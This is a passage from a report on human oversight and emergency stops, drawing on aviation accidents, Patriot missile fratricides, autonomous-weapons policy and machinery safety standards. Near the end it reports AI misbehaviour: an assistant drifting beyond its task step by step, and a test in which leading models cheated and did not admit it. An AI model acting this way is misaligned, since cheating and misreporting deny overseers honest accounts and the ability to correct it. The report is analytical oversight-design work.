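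The stall experiment helps to show how much time such an assessment should allow. The pilots faced only one problem and had practised the recovery in the same session, but when surprised they took more than 4 seconds on average to make their first input. If a manufacturer allowed only a few seconds for the entire response, many pilots would run out of time before touching the controls. A crew that also had to work out which of several alarms mattered would probably need longer.

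The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. In the first group, on existing designs, it asked that safety assessments of the MAX and other passenger aircraft consider how every possible alert would affect the pilots' recognition and response. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that where pilots might not behave as the manufacturer had assumed, the NTSB wanted better alerts, procedures or training to make this less likely and less dangerous. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to develop reliable methods of testing such assumptions and write those methods into its regulations and guidance.

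NTSB recommendations do not bind the FAA. In a covering letter, the NTSB (2019) asked the FAA to say within 90 days what it had done or intended to do about them.

The recommendations come close to what Green wants for government algorithms, since they would require evidence that people can do a task before a design relies on them. They also attribute the problem to the assessment rather than the pilots. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. Both crashes were still under investigation, so the report did not establish whether the pilots had acted correctly. An assumption about pilots in general can be wrong whether or not they did.

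The captains of both flights had final authority under the ICAO rule. That authority didn't help them decide which alarm to attend to first, and it gave them no physical power over software that kept counteracting what they did.

### Sixteen seconds to turn back

The captain's authority was more useful on US Airways flight 1549. On 15 January 2009, about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds and lost almost all thrust in both engines, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived.

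Pilots later tried to do better than Sullenberger in simulators at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. CBS News reported that they repeatedly landed at LaGuardia by turning back as soon as the engines lost power. Sullenberger could have barely done the same, and only if he had decided at once, with almost no time to assess the situation.

According to flight-path calculations, the crew had about 16 seconds after the bird strike to turn back before the aircraft was too low to glide to a runway at LaGuardia. A crew that spent 35 seconds recognising the failure, trying to restart the engines and comparing the options would turn back about 19 seconds too late, and the aircraft would come down short of the airport in a densely populated area.

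The simulator pilots showed that the aircraft could have reached a runway, but they knew what had failed and where they were going, so their flights are not evidence that a crew could have made the decision in time.

Sullenberger also gained time by choosing the river. A return to LaGuardia had to begin within seconds, while a water landing left him minutes to prepare. He gave up the chance of saving the aircraft for an outcome he was more likely to achieve. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the NTSB's conclusion that ditching gave the people on board a better chance of surviving than trying to reach an airport.

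His authority mattered because it let him make this choice without persuading anyone else. Even a short discussion with the airline would have used up the time. But his authority helped only because he had correctly understood that both engines had failed and that the runways were probably out of reach. Ditching also requires a suitable stretch of water, so the outcome doesn't mean that it is generally the safer choice.

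### When the pilot overrides the right response

Another crew used the same authority that year, with disastrous results. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a study of trainee pilots, describes the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 at Clarence Center, New York. The aircraft stalled unexpectedly, and the crew overrode an automatic safety system by pulling back on the controls when they should have pushed forward.

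The 737 MAX and Colgan cases thus suggest opposite rules on whether pilots or automation should have final authority. The MAX pilots needed the power to override automation that was wrong, while the people on the Colgan flight would have been safer if the automation had overridden the pilots. Better information about what the automation is doing, which Dekker and Woods demand, might help in both situations, but only if the pilots can take it in while startled and surprised.

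Air France flight 447 crashed although its crew had minutes, rather than seconds, to respond. In June 2009 the Airbus lost reliable speed readings at cruising altitude over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft then stalled. The pilots had working controls and, at first, enough height to recover, but they did not recognise the stall, and everyone on board died. The crew had authority, training and time, but extra time helps only if people use it to correct a mistaken view of the situation.

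### What authority saves, and what it cannot

Final authority shortens the decision stage because the pilot doesn't have to ask for permission. When only seconds remain, as on flight 1549, the time saved can determine whether the pilot acts in time.

Final authority does little to help a pilot notice and understand a problem, and the experiments suggest that surprise does most of its harm at those stages. With more time, the pilot can make better use of this authority by comparing options and breaking a rule that prevents the best one. But a pilot who has misread the situation has the same authority, and using it could make the situation worse.

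Training can help pilots understand what is happening if it includes unexpected events. Chen and colleagues note that European and American regulators now include startle and surprise in upset-recovery training. In a simulator, pilots who had practised with varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with an unexpected situation than pilots who had practised in the usual way. Casner recommends varying the emergencies and sometimes taking pilots by surprise.

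Even good training may not keep pace with the automation. In an FAA-funded review, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that a modern aircraft can get into too many different states for checklists to cover them all. They think unexpected events will become rarer and less alike as the automation improves. A growing share of Bainbridge's hard cases would then be ones nobody has seen before.

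Pilots can still be a useful safeguard. The study of trainees reports 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights in recent years, compared with 40 per million in 1959. Better aircraft, engines and air traffic control account for some of that improvement, so it doesn't measure how well pilots intervene. Landman and colleagues also cite evidence that automation surprises airline pilots quite often, usually without consequences.

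People who oversee AI systems face weaker training requirements than pilots. The EU AI Act requires them to have training and authority, but it doesn't require simulators, regular tests or practice with unexpected failures. Operators who pass a shutdown drill that their company announced in advance have repeated only the first half of Casner's experiment, in which all eighteen pilots did everything right.

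## Patriot missile crews and the seconds allowed for a veto

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software identifies a target, and a small crew has to approve or cancel the shot before the target arrives. The US Army crews who operated it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had passed their drills, but over eleven days Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen.

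### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot radar tracks objects in the air, and software classifies each one as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The software uses the object's flight profile and other characteristics, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. One characteristic is whether the object answers an electronic query called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). Friendly aircraft carry equipment that should reply automatically, but it can fail, so silence doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile.

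John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot for the Army since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) where the crew can intervene. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator consents, which puts the operator in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which puts the operator on the loop. The operator can also abort the missile in flight, so the veto window continues for some seconds after launch.

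Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and more chance of misidentifying it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile was too fast and complicated for an operator to control each step.

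### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew's display showed one coming directly towards them.

The Patriot crew sent an IFF query to the Tornado and got no reply. The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about, most likely in the power supply. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor, although they would not have helped if the fault had silenced both modes.

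The crew had little else to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of who was flying where. They fired, killing both airmen.

Accounts differ widely on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds, but in a discussion of ballistic missiles, which leave less time. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, which would include the interceptor's flight. The British figure deserves the most weight because the board investigated this accident in detail, using witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The one-minute and 10-second figures could both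 be right if the crew had a minute and used only the first few seconds.

It is also unclear whether the crew consented to the launch or failed to veto it. According to the British summary, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile, while Hawley traces the accident to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The outcome would have been the same either way, because the crew believed the display. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence.

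### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) describes another incident during the invasion, in which an American F-16 pilot found a Patriot radar targeting him, took it for an enemy missile system, and fired on the battery. People targeted by an automated weapon have no veto over it, and firing was the only defense this pilot had.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until a person returned it to "ready".

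On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and its command centre marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The reports made the operators "increasingly confident". Patriot missiles then destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

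The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge there said only "Bring your launchers to ready", intending to prepare for a shot. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because the order to ready the launchers also caused one to fire.

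Hawley also disagrees with the Post about what the crews saw. The Post says they mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference created a false track and that, with no missile there, the interceptor homed in on the jet. His team read the boards of inquiry's documents, whereas the Post had only a summary.

The officer could still have aborted the shot after launch. An Army board decided that he had enough evidence to do so and recommended a formal reprimand, a judgment Hawley considers unfair hindsight. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. So the crews escaped much of the blame that Elish's "moral crumple zone" would predict.

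### Would ten more seconds have helped?

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three weaknesses. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The battery was also largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

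With so many friendly aircraft about, even rare errors mattered. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But US batteries carried out only 11 engagements in total:

share of engagements that were false = 2 ÷ (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had made the same two errors, the share of errors would have been about 2%. To judge how far to trust an alarm, a crew therefore needs to know both the system's error rate and how many real missiles to expect.

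The kind of alarm also mattered. Of the ten tracks that Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were real. The only track it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case proves little, but the British board also thought the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were much too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world rather than just those Iraq might have.

Hawley puts more emphasis on the Army's training and attitudes. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but this information did not reach the training courses. Crews practised routines instead of difficult judgements, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Its culture was one of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Hawley sees automation bias in the result but blames the crews less than the people who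 designed the system and the crews' jobs. Long waits made the work harder. A general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

Ten more seconds would have given the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado little new information. They had already sent the IFF query, and they could not have loaded the missing codes or restored their data link in that time. They might have called the neighbouring battery, but their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The British board thought a better view of the wider operation would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

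Waiting to fire might still have saved the aircraft, because the board found that the software would probably have reclassified the track once the Tornado's flight path changed. The board did not say how long that would have taken. The delay would have helped even if the crew understood the situation no better, but if the track had been a real missile, waiting would have given it more time to reach them.

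Extra time might even have made the F/A-18 crews more certain of their mistake. They treated the second battery's report as confirmation, but its value depends on whether the two radars could be wrong for the same reason:

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

Suppose each radar shows a false missile in one case in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. But if interference or shared software makes the second radar wrong half the time when the first is wrong, both will be wrong in one case in 200. More reports from Patriot radars would have been less useful than one from a different kind of source, such as a radar aircraft that had followed the jet from its target.

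A lack of independent information contributed to a similar accident in December 2024. The US cruiser Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18s returning from Yemen for anti-ship missiles, destroyed one and narrowly missed the other, according to Task & Purpose. The crew of the destroyed jet ejected. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average and that a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

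Some of these weaknesses come from how the military buys its systems. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shoot-downs to support its theory that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. Hawley similarly objects that the military sets a system's requirements early and doesn't test how people use it until little can be changed.

After 2003, the Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But in a 2006 test of new software, Hawley's team still saw frequent mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them. The Army's evaluators concluded that the training standard did not fully prepare operators to use the software.

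### When to require consent

Veto and consent produce different results only when the crew does not respond in time.

| What the crew does | Veto, real missile | Veto, friendly aircraft | Consent, real missile | Consent, friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges correctly in time | System fires | Aircraft survives | System fires | Aircraft survives |
| Does not respond in time | System fires | System fires at aircraft | Missile gets through | Aircraft survives |
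| Accepts the classification without checking | System fires | System fires at aircraft | System fires | System fires at aircraft |

The last row comes closest to what happened to the Tornado. Requiring consent does not protect a friendly aircraft if the crew always consents. Hawley calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

If the crew doesn't respond, the better default depends on the same comparison as in automatic braking. With *p* as the probability of a real missile, firing by default does less harm when:

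*p* × harm from a missile that gets through > (1 − *p*) × harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft

The 2003 record gives *p* = 9 ÷ 11, or about 82%. At that probability, firing is the better default if a missile that gets through would do more than about 22% of the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. A ballistic missile that hits a crowded camp could easily do more than that. But the calculation assumes that the interceptor always works, and the 11 engagements exclude any false tracks that crews rejected. It also averages over different threats, and the probability was much lower for a supposed anti-radiation missile when friendly aircraft were flying home through the area.

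Defenders of automatic fire can point to Patriot's success against real missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But the board noted that these missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

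The case for a veto is stronger in a mass attack. Suppose ten missiles arrive together, the crew has 40 seconds to launch against them, and an operator needs 8 seconds to approve each shot. The operator could approve only five. With a veto, the system could engage all ten while the operator looked for any target that seemed wrong. Approving all ten at once would also be fast enough, but the operator would no longer be judging each target. Hawley criticizes Patriot but agrees that such attacks require a high degree of automation. He warns that operators who trust the system too little can also cause failure by holding it back.

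After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. The restriction did no harm because Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, but the Air Force could not have known that in advance. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

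These results support choosing between veto and consent according to the threat. A veto is easier to justify during a mass ballistic missile attack, when waiting is very dangerous and the system's classification is more likely to be right. Requiring consent makes more sense for an isolated, ambiguous track among friendly aircraft, provided the operator has another source to check. Commanders would have to choose the mode in advance, since the crew won't have time to debate it once a missile appears.

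### What the Pentagon's directive requires

US policy allows either arrangement. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the original 2012 directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

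The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operators intended or, if it cannot, to terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator. It also defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that lets operators intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. That definition comes closer to a time budget than the stop clause in the EU AI Act, although it does not specify a number of seconds or require independent information for the operator.

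The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires senior officials to approve them before development and again before use. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against mass or very fast attacks, provided they do not select people as targets. With this exemption, the Pentagon largely accepts the argument that missile defence sometimes cannot wait for human consent.

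The policy may soon change. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine contrasts these with current systems, in which a person initiates the action, and suggests that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That could be true of today's systems even if later ones work as the doctrine describes.

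A presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and called for clearer definitions, because people routinely confuse operator-supervised weapons with other kinds. If AI begins to initiate attacks under human monitoring, an operator's failure to intervene will count as permission to fire, as it did in Patriot's automatic mode.

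## Emergency and protective stops on machines

A Patriot crew's veto was sometimes the last protection a friendly aircraft had. Engineers who design presses, saws and factory robots try not to make a person the last protection. They fit most machines with an emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand. But they rely mainly on guards, which keep people away from moving parts, and on protective stops, which a safety function triggers automatically.

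### Why the button comes last

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that the stop be "initiated by a single human action" and override whatever else the machine is doing, as Perez notes. The standard treats the emergency stop only as a supplement to guards and automatic stops.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, has a similar order of preference. It defines a safety function as one that serves to eliminate a risk or, if that is not possible, to reduce it. A fixed guard over a press can eliminate the risk of a crushed hand without anyone paying attention. So can a sensor that stops the press when a hand comes near, as long as the sensor works. A stop button helps only if somebody notices the danger, understands it and reaches the button, and by then the hand may already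 be in the press.

The current law, the Machinery Directive of 2006, requires most machinery to have one or more emergency stop devices, according to the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)*. The two exceptions are hand-held and hand-guided machines, and machines on which the device would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time.

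A supplement can still be valuable. If the two kinds of protection fail independently:

P(injury) = P(automatic protection fails) × P(nobody stops the machine in time)

Suppose the automatic protection fails in one dangerous event in 1,000, and someone presses the emergency stop button in time in half of those cases. One dangerous event in 2,000 then ends in an injury. If the button is the only protection, half of all dangerous events end in an injury. The button halves the risk either way, but the remaining risk is small only when the machine also has automatic protection. The calculation understates the risk if one fault, such as a cut cable, can disable both the sensor and the button.

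### Stops that nobody has to press

The Machinery Regulation is due to replace the directive in January 2027. Several of its rules require machines to stop without waiting for a person to decide. A woodworking machine must have an automatic brake if someone could touch the tool while it slows to a stop, and the brake must stop the tool "in a sufficiently short time". The rule ties this time to the danger rather than setting a number of seconds.

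Hand-held machines generally must not keep running after the operator lets go of the handles. Machines usually run until someone stops them, but a machine that follows this rule runs only while the operator holds on. If the operator faints or trips and lets go, it stops without anyone having to press a button.

Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically and immediately in four situations:

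- the driver loses control
- the machine receives a stop signal
- the system detects a fault in a safety-related part
- no validation signal arrives within a specified time

Only a stop signal normally depends on a person deciding to stop. The last rule is similar to the Metropolitan Railway's instruction to treat silence after a detonator as a danger signal. The specified time matters because a machine moving at 2 metres per second that waits half a second for the signal travels a metre before it starts braking.

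The strictest rules apply to autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless vehicle in a warehouse or a robot in a field. Depending on the risk, the machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. A supervisor may watch from a distance, but the control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while following the supervisor's orders.

The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must show the supervisor completely and accurately what it is doing, and alert them when a situation requires intervention. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has no such requirement.

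Oddly, one provision, read literally, lets the supervisor act remotely, even to stop the machine, only while they can see its working area, directly or indirectly. A failed camera could therefore prevent the supervisor from stopping the machine remotely when they most want to. This is tolerable only because the machine has to protect people without the supervisor's help.

### When cutting the power is the wrong stop

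Cutting a machine's power to stop it can prolong the danger or create a new one. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories.

| Stop category | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | A heavy tool may coast, or a gripper may drop its load |
| 1 | The control system brings the machine to rest, then removes the power | A control fault may delay the stop |
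| 2 | The control system brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on | A later fault may set the machine moving again |

Suppose a saw blade takes 20 seconds to coast to rest, but its motor can brake it in 2. If the saw has no separate brake, a category 0 stop takes ten times as long to stop the blade as a category 1 stop. For a small drill that stops almost as soon as it loses power, category 0 is simpler and less can go wrong.

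The right way to stop a machine also depends on who is on it. Perez describes a "glide stop" that Washington's transit authority used for ordinary escalator halts. It brought the steps to rest gradually, within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), to avoid throwing riders forward. At a typical escalator speed of half a metre per second, steady braking over that distance takes about six seconds. That much time and movement could be disastrous for someone whose clothing is caught, so an emergency stop acts immediately, though it can injure people standing on the steps.

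Under US workplace law, a court that halts a dangerous operation cannot bar the workers needed to end it "in a safe and orderly manner". For example, they may be the only people who know the sequence for shutting down a chemical plant.

A machine can also do harm after it stops, as the train at Lac-Mégantic did when its brakes lost their air supply. The Machinery Regulation addresses a smaller version of this problem in pesticide sprayers. The operator must be able to stop spraying immediately, and the sprayer must not leak while spraying is stopped.

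### How far away the sensor has to be

A protective stop works only if the machine stops before the person reaches it. Suppose a light curtain (a row of light beams) stands in front of a robot. When someone breaks a beam, the sensor responds, the control system reacts and the robot brakes. If these steps take time *T* in total and the person keeps walking at speed *K*, the person covers *K* × *T* before the robot stops.

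The light curtain also needs to stand a little further away, because a hand may be well past the beams before the sensor detects anyone. If *C* is the allowance for this reach, the minimum distance between the light curtain and the danger is:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

This is the long-established form of the rule in ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a total stopping time of 0.5 seconds and an allowance of 0.85 metres:

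*S* = 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.65 metres

Now suppose that the light curtain only sounds an alarm, and that a colleague needs 1.5 seconds to see what is happening and press a button. The total time rises to 2 seconds, and the person approaching covers another 2.4 metres:

*S* = 1.6 × 2 + 0.85 = 4.05 metres

Few factories would have that much space around every machine, and 1.5 seconds is optimistic for a colleague with other work to do. A machine's stopping time is about the same each time an engineer measures it. A colleague might take anywhere from a second to several minutes to react, or might not be there at all, so no single number would be safe to use in the calculation. The rule is therefore based on the machine's stopping time and does not rely on a bystander.

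The formula is the report's earlier test in another form. Rearranged, it gives the longest stopping time that a particular distance allows:

*T* ≤ (*S* − *C*) ÷ *K*

With a light curtain, the sensor's response replaces the time a person would need to notice, understand, decide and act. If the factory has room to place the curtain only 1.2 metres from the robot, the stop must take no more than 0.22 seconds. An employer whose robot needs 0.5 seconds would have to slow it down, fit better brakes or put up a fence.

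This distance is sufficient only if the assumed stopping time and walking speed are correct. If worn brakes raise the stopping time from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, the light curtain should stand 32 centimetres further away, even though the sensor still works. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers the 0.8 metres allowed for walking in 0.27 seconds, 0.23 seconds before the robot stops. The safeguard therefore requires regular measurements of the stopping time and a realistic estimate of how people approach.

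### Robots that work beside people

A fixed distance is inconvenient when a person and a robot share a job, because the robot would stop whenever the person came near. The robot standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 describe a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track how far away people are. The robot slows down as they approach and stops if they come too close.

The calculation is similar, except that the robot may also be moving towards the person. If the robot reacts after time *T*ᵣ and then brakes steadily to rest in time *T*ₛ, the distance between them must be at least:

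person's speed × (*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + robot's speed × (*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ ÷ 2) + allowance

While braking, the robot travels half as far as it would at full speed in the same time. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot moves at 1 metre per second and takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to stop. With the same allowance of 0.85 metres, they must stay 1.95 metres apart. If the robot halves its speed, its braking time also halves, and the distance falls to 1.43 metres.

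Slowing down thus lets the person come half a metre closer without stopping the work. It also reduces the number of unwanted stops, and people have a reason to disable a safeguard that keeps interrupting production. Another method lets the robot touch people but limits its force so that contact shouldn't injure them. The robot then doesn't have to stop before a person reaches it, but limiting its force doesn't make contact safe if it is holding a sharp tool such as a knife.

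Someone who has no stop button can sometimes trigger a machine's sensors on purpose. Herrmann imagines a driver whose car is parking itself and is about to roll onto the soil around a tree. She could stand between the car and the tree so that the car detects an obstacle and changes direction sooner. Herrmann calls this brave, but it is a poor substitute for a stop control because she would endanger herself to protect the tree. He also wants the driver to be able to find out why the car ignored the tree. Its sensors may not be designed to recognise the soil as something to avoid, or a camera may be dirty.

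### Twenty-two minutes at Davis station

The formula applies when people have too little time, but a manual stop can fail even when they have plenty of it, as the escalator death at Davis station in February 2026 shows.

Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people passed a man trapped in an escalator over 22 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The man had no pulse by the time a transit employee stopped the escalator.

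La Opinión's *Hombre murió atrapado en una escalera mecánica en Boston* (2026) reports that a man trapped in a Boston escalator struggled to free himself and take off his coat, and stopped moving only as the minutes passed. Emergency crews got him breathing again, but he died after ten days in a coma. Nobody can say exactly how late a stop could still have saved him, but he visibly struggled for far longer than the second or two it takes to press a marked button.

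The failure came earlier, when people had to understand the danger and decide to act. The two passengers who briefly pulled at him must have realised he needed help, but they tried to free him while the steps kept moving. Others may not have understood what they were seeing. Many of them were on a staircase beside the escalator, according to the press account that Perez cites. One person watched for a few seconds and then walked away.

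This much inaction seems to be unusual. Perez cites a study by Richard Philpot and colleagues of public conflicts recorded on security cameras, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten cases. However, that study concerned disputes between people, and intervening is not the same as stopping a machine. By its measure, the two people who pulled at the man at Davis would count as intervening.

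The escalator did not stop itself either. Staff inspected it, found no technical fault and returned it to service, so a machine can evidently pass such an inspection and still keep running with someone caught in it. To stop itself, the escalator would have needed a sensor that could recognise trapped clothing, and a way to test that sensor. Similar accidents had killed people in the same transit network in 2005 and 2009, so its managers had reason to expect another.

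After the death, the transit authority pointed out that anyone may press the stop button. Relying on passengers to do so makes untrained people responsible for a machine the authority runs. The man's sister wants the authority to admit that it failed him. Robert Cotton, an escalator consultant quoted by Infobae, said the authority had breached the high duty of care that the law places on public carriers. The authority's general manager, Phil Eng, said the inspector on duty had started work at 4:45 and was completing the checks for opening the station. A criminal investigation was still open in May.

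Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that the woman whose clothing caught in the same escalator on 31 July escaped with a hand injury because another passenger pressed the stop button. Publicity about the death may have helped as much as the authority's campaign. But WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the passenger who pressed the button was just ahead of her as she reached the bottom. A passenger there would already have been close to the button.

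### The cost of letting anyone stop a machine

Operators have sometimes made stop buttons harder to find because people also press them for no good reason. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Signs alone are not enough, since the Davis button was already marked.

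The fear of misuse has some basis. A British rail company counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each. Railways mostly respond with fines, which deter some pranks while keeping the alarm accessible to people who need it.

Responsibility can also be hard to establish when anyone could have pressed the stop button. In *Holzhauer v. Saks*, a 1997 escalator case, a Maryland court refused to infer from the accident alone that the operator had been negligent. Such a ruling makes sense if a stranger may have caused the stop, but it leaves an injured rider to prove what happened.

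These drawbacks are another reason not to make the emergency stop button the main safeguard. If a protective stop prevents most accidents, the button is only a backup, and the operator can make it easy to notice and accept some needless stops.

### What AI can and cannot borrow from machines

The safety-distance formula needs three measurements, all of which an engineer can take with a tape measure and a clock. Many harms from AI involve no comparable quantities. When a program ranks job applicants unfairly, for example, there is no approach speed to measure, and no sensor can detect when the ranking becomes unfair.

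Even a system that acts step by step may give no clear signal that it should be stopped. Perez describes an ordinary AI assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time. No single step would justify a stop, and the problem appears only when someone looks at the steps together. This is far harder to detect than the trigger for a light curtain, which only has to register whether a person has broken the beam.

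A machine also cannot mislead the sensors that guard it, whereas an AI system may tamper with the evidence about its own behaviour. Perez cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every leading model tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it. This is a reason to keep the monitoring where the system cannot tamper with it, although cheating in a test is not the same as disabling a safeguard.

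The Machinery Regulation is also a limited legal comparison for AI systems, because it applies only to equipment with at least one moving part and excludes most road vehicles, aircraft and weapons. It can cover an AI program that controls a warehouse robot, and the European Union expressly counts software among the possible safety components. It does not cover a program that only moves money or deletes files.

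Some of this engineering still applies to AI agents. A company can make an agent's permissions expire unless a separate program renews them every few seconds, just as a remote-controlled machine stops when its validation signal fails. Revoking all of an agent's passwords at once resembles a category 0 stop, and may leave scheduled tasks and half-finished transactions on other computers. Cancelling those tasks and transactions before revoking the passwords resembles a category 1 stop. If the agent has to do the cancelling, the company should set a deadline and revoke the passwords then, even if the agent hasn't finished.

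## Fallback to a minimal risk condition when nobody takes over

Regulators require some cars to stop themselves when a driver ignores a takeover request. The car must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state for when the trip cannot safely continue. Stopping can itself be dangerous, because a car that halts on a motorway may be in front of a lorry, whereas a factory robot that halts when someone breaks a light beam is usually safe once it is still. If this fallback works, the law can make a system reasonably safe without relying on anyone to respond.

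### Who performs the fallback

In driving automation, the fallback is the response when the system can no longer drive. Who has to perform it depends on the SAE level.

At Level 2 the driver performs the fallback. In slides for a UN meeting, Bocharov (2021) points out that, besides the danger of complacency, a poor Level 2 system can need so many corrections that it gets in the driver's way. At Level 3 the driver still performs the fallback, but only when the system prompts them to. At Level 4 the system performs the fallback, so the car can travel with nobody in it.

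Level 3 relies on the driver to take over when prompted, but the driver may be asleep, ill or slow. Regulators therefore require Level 3 cars to have their own fallback. Even at Level 2, UN Regulation 171 requires the car to stop if the driver ignores its warnings. Level 3 thus differs from Level 2 more in what the driver may do before a warning than in whether the car can stop without the driver.

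### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

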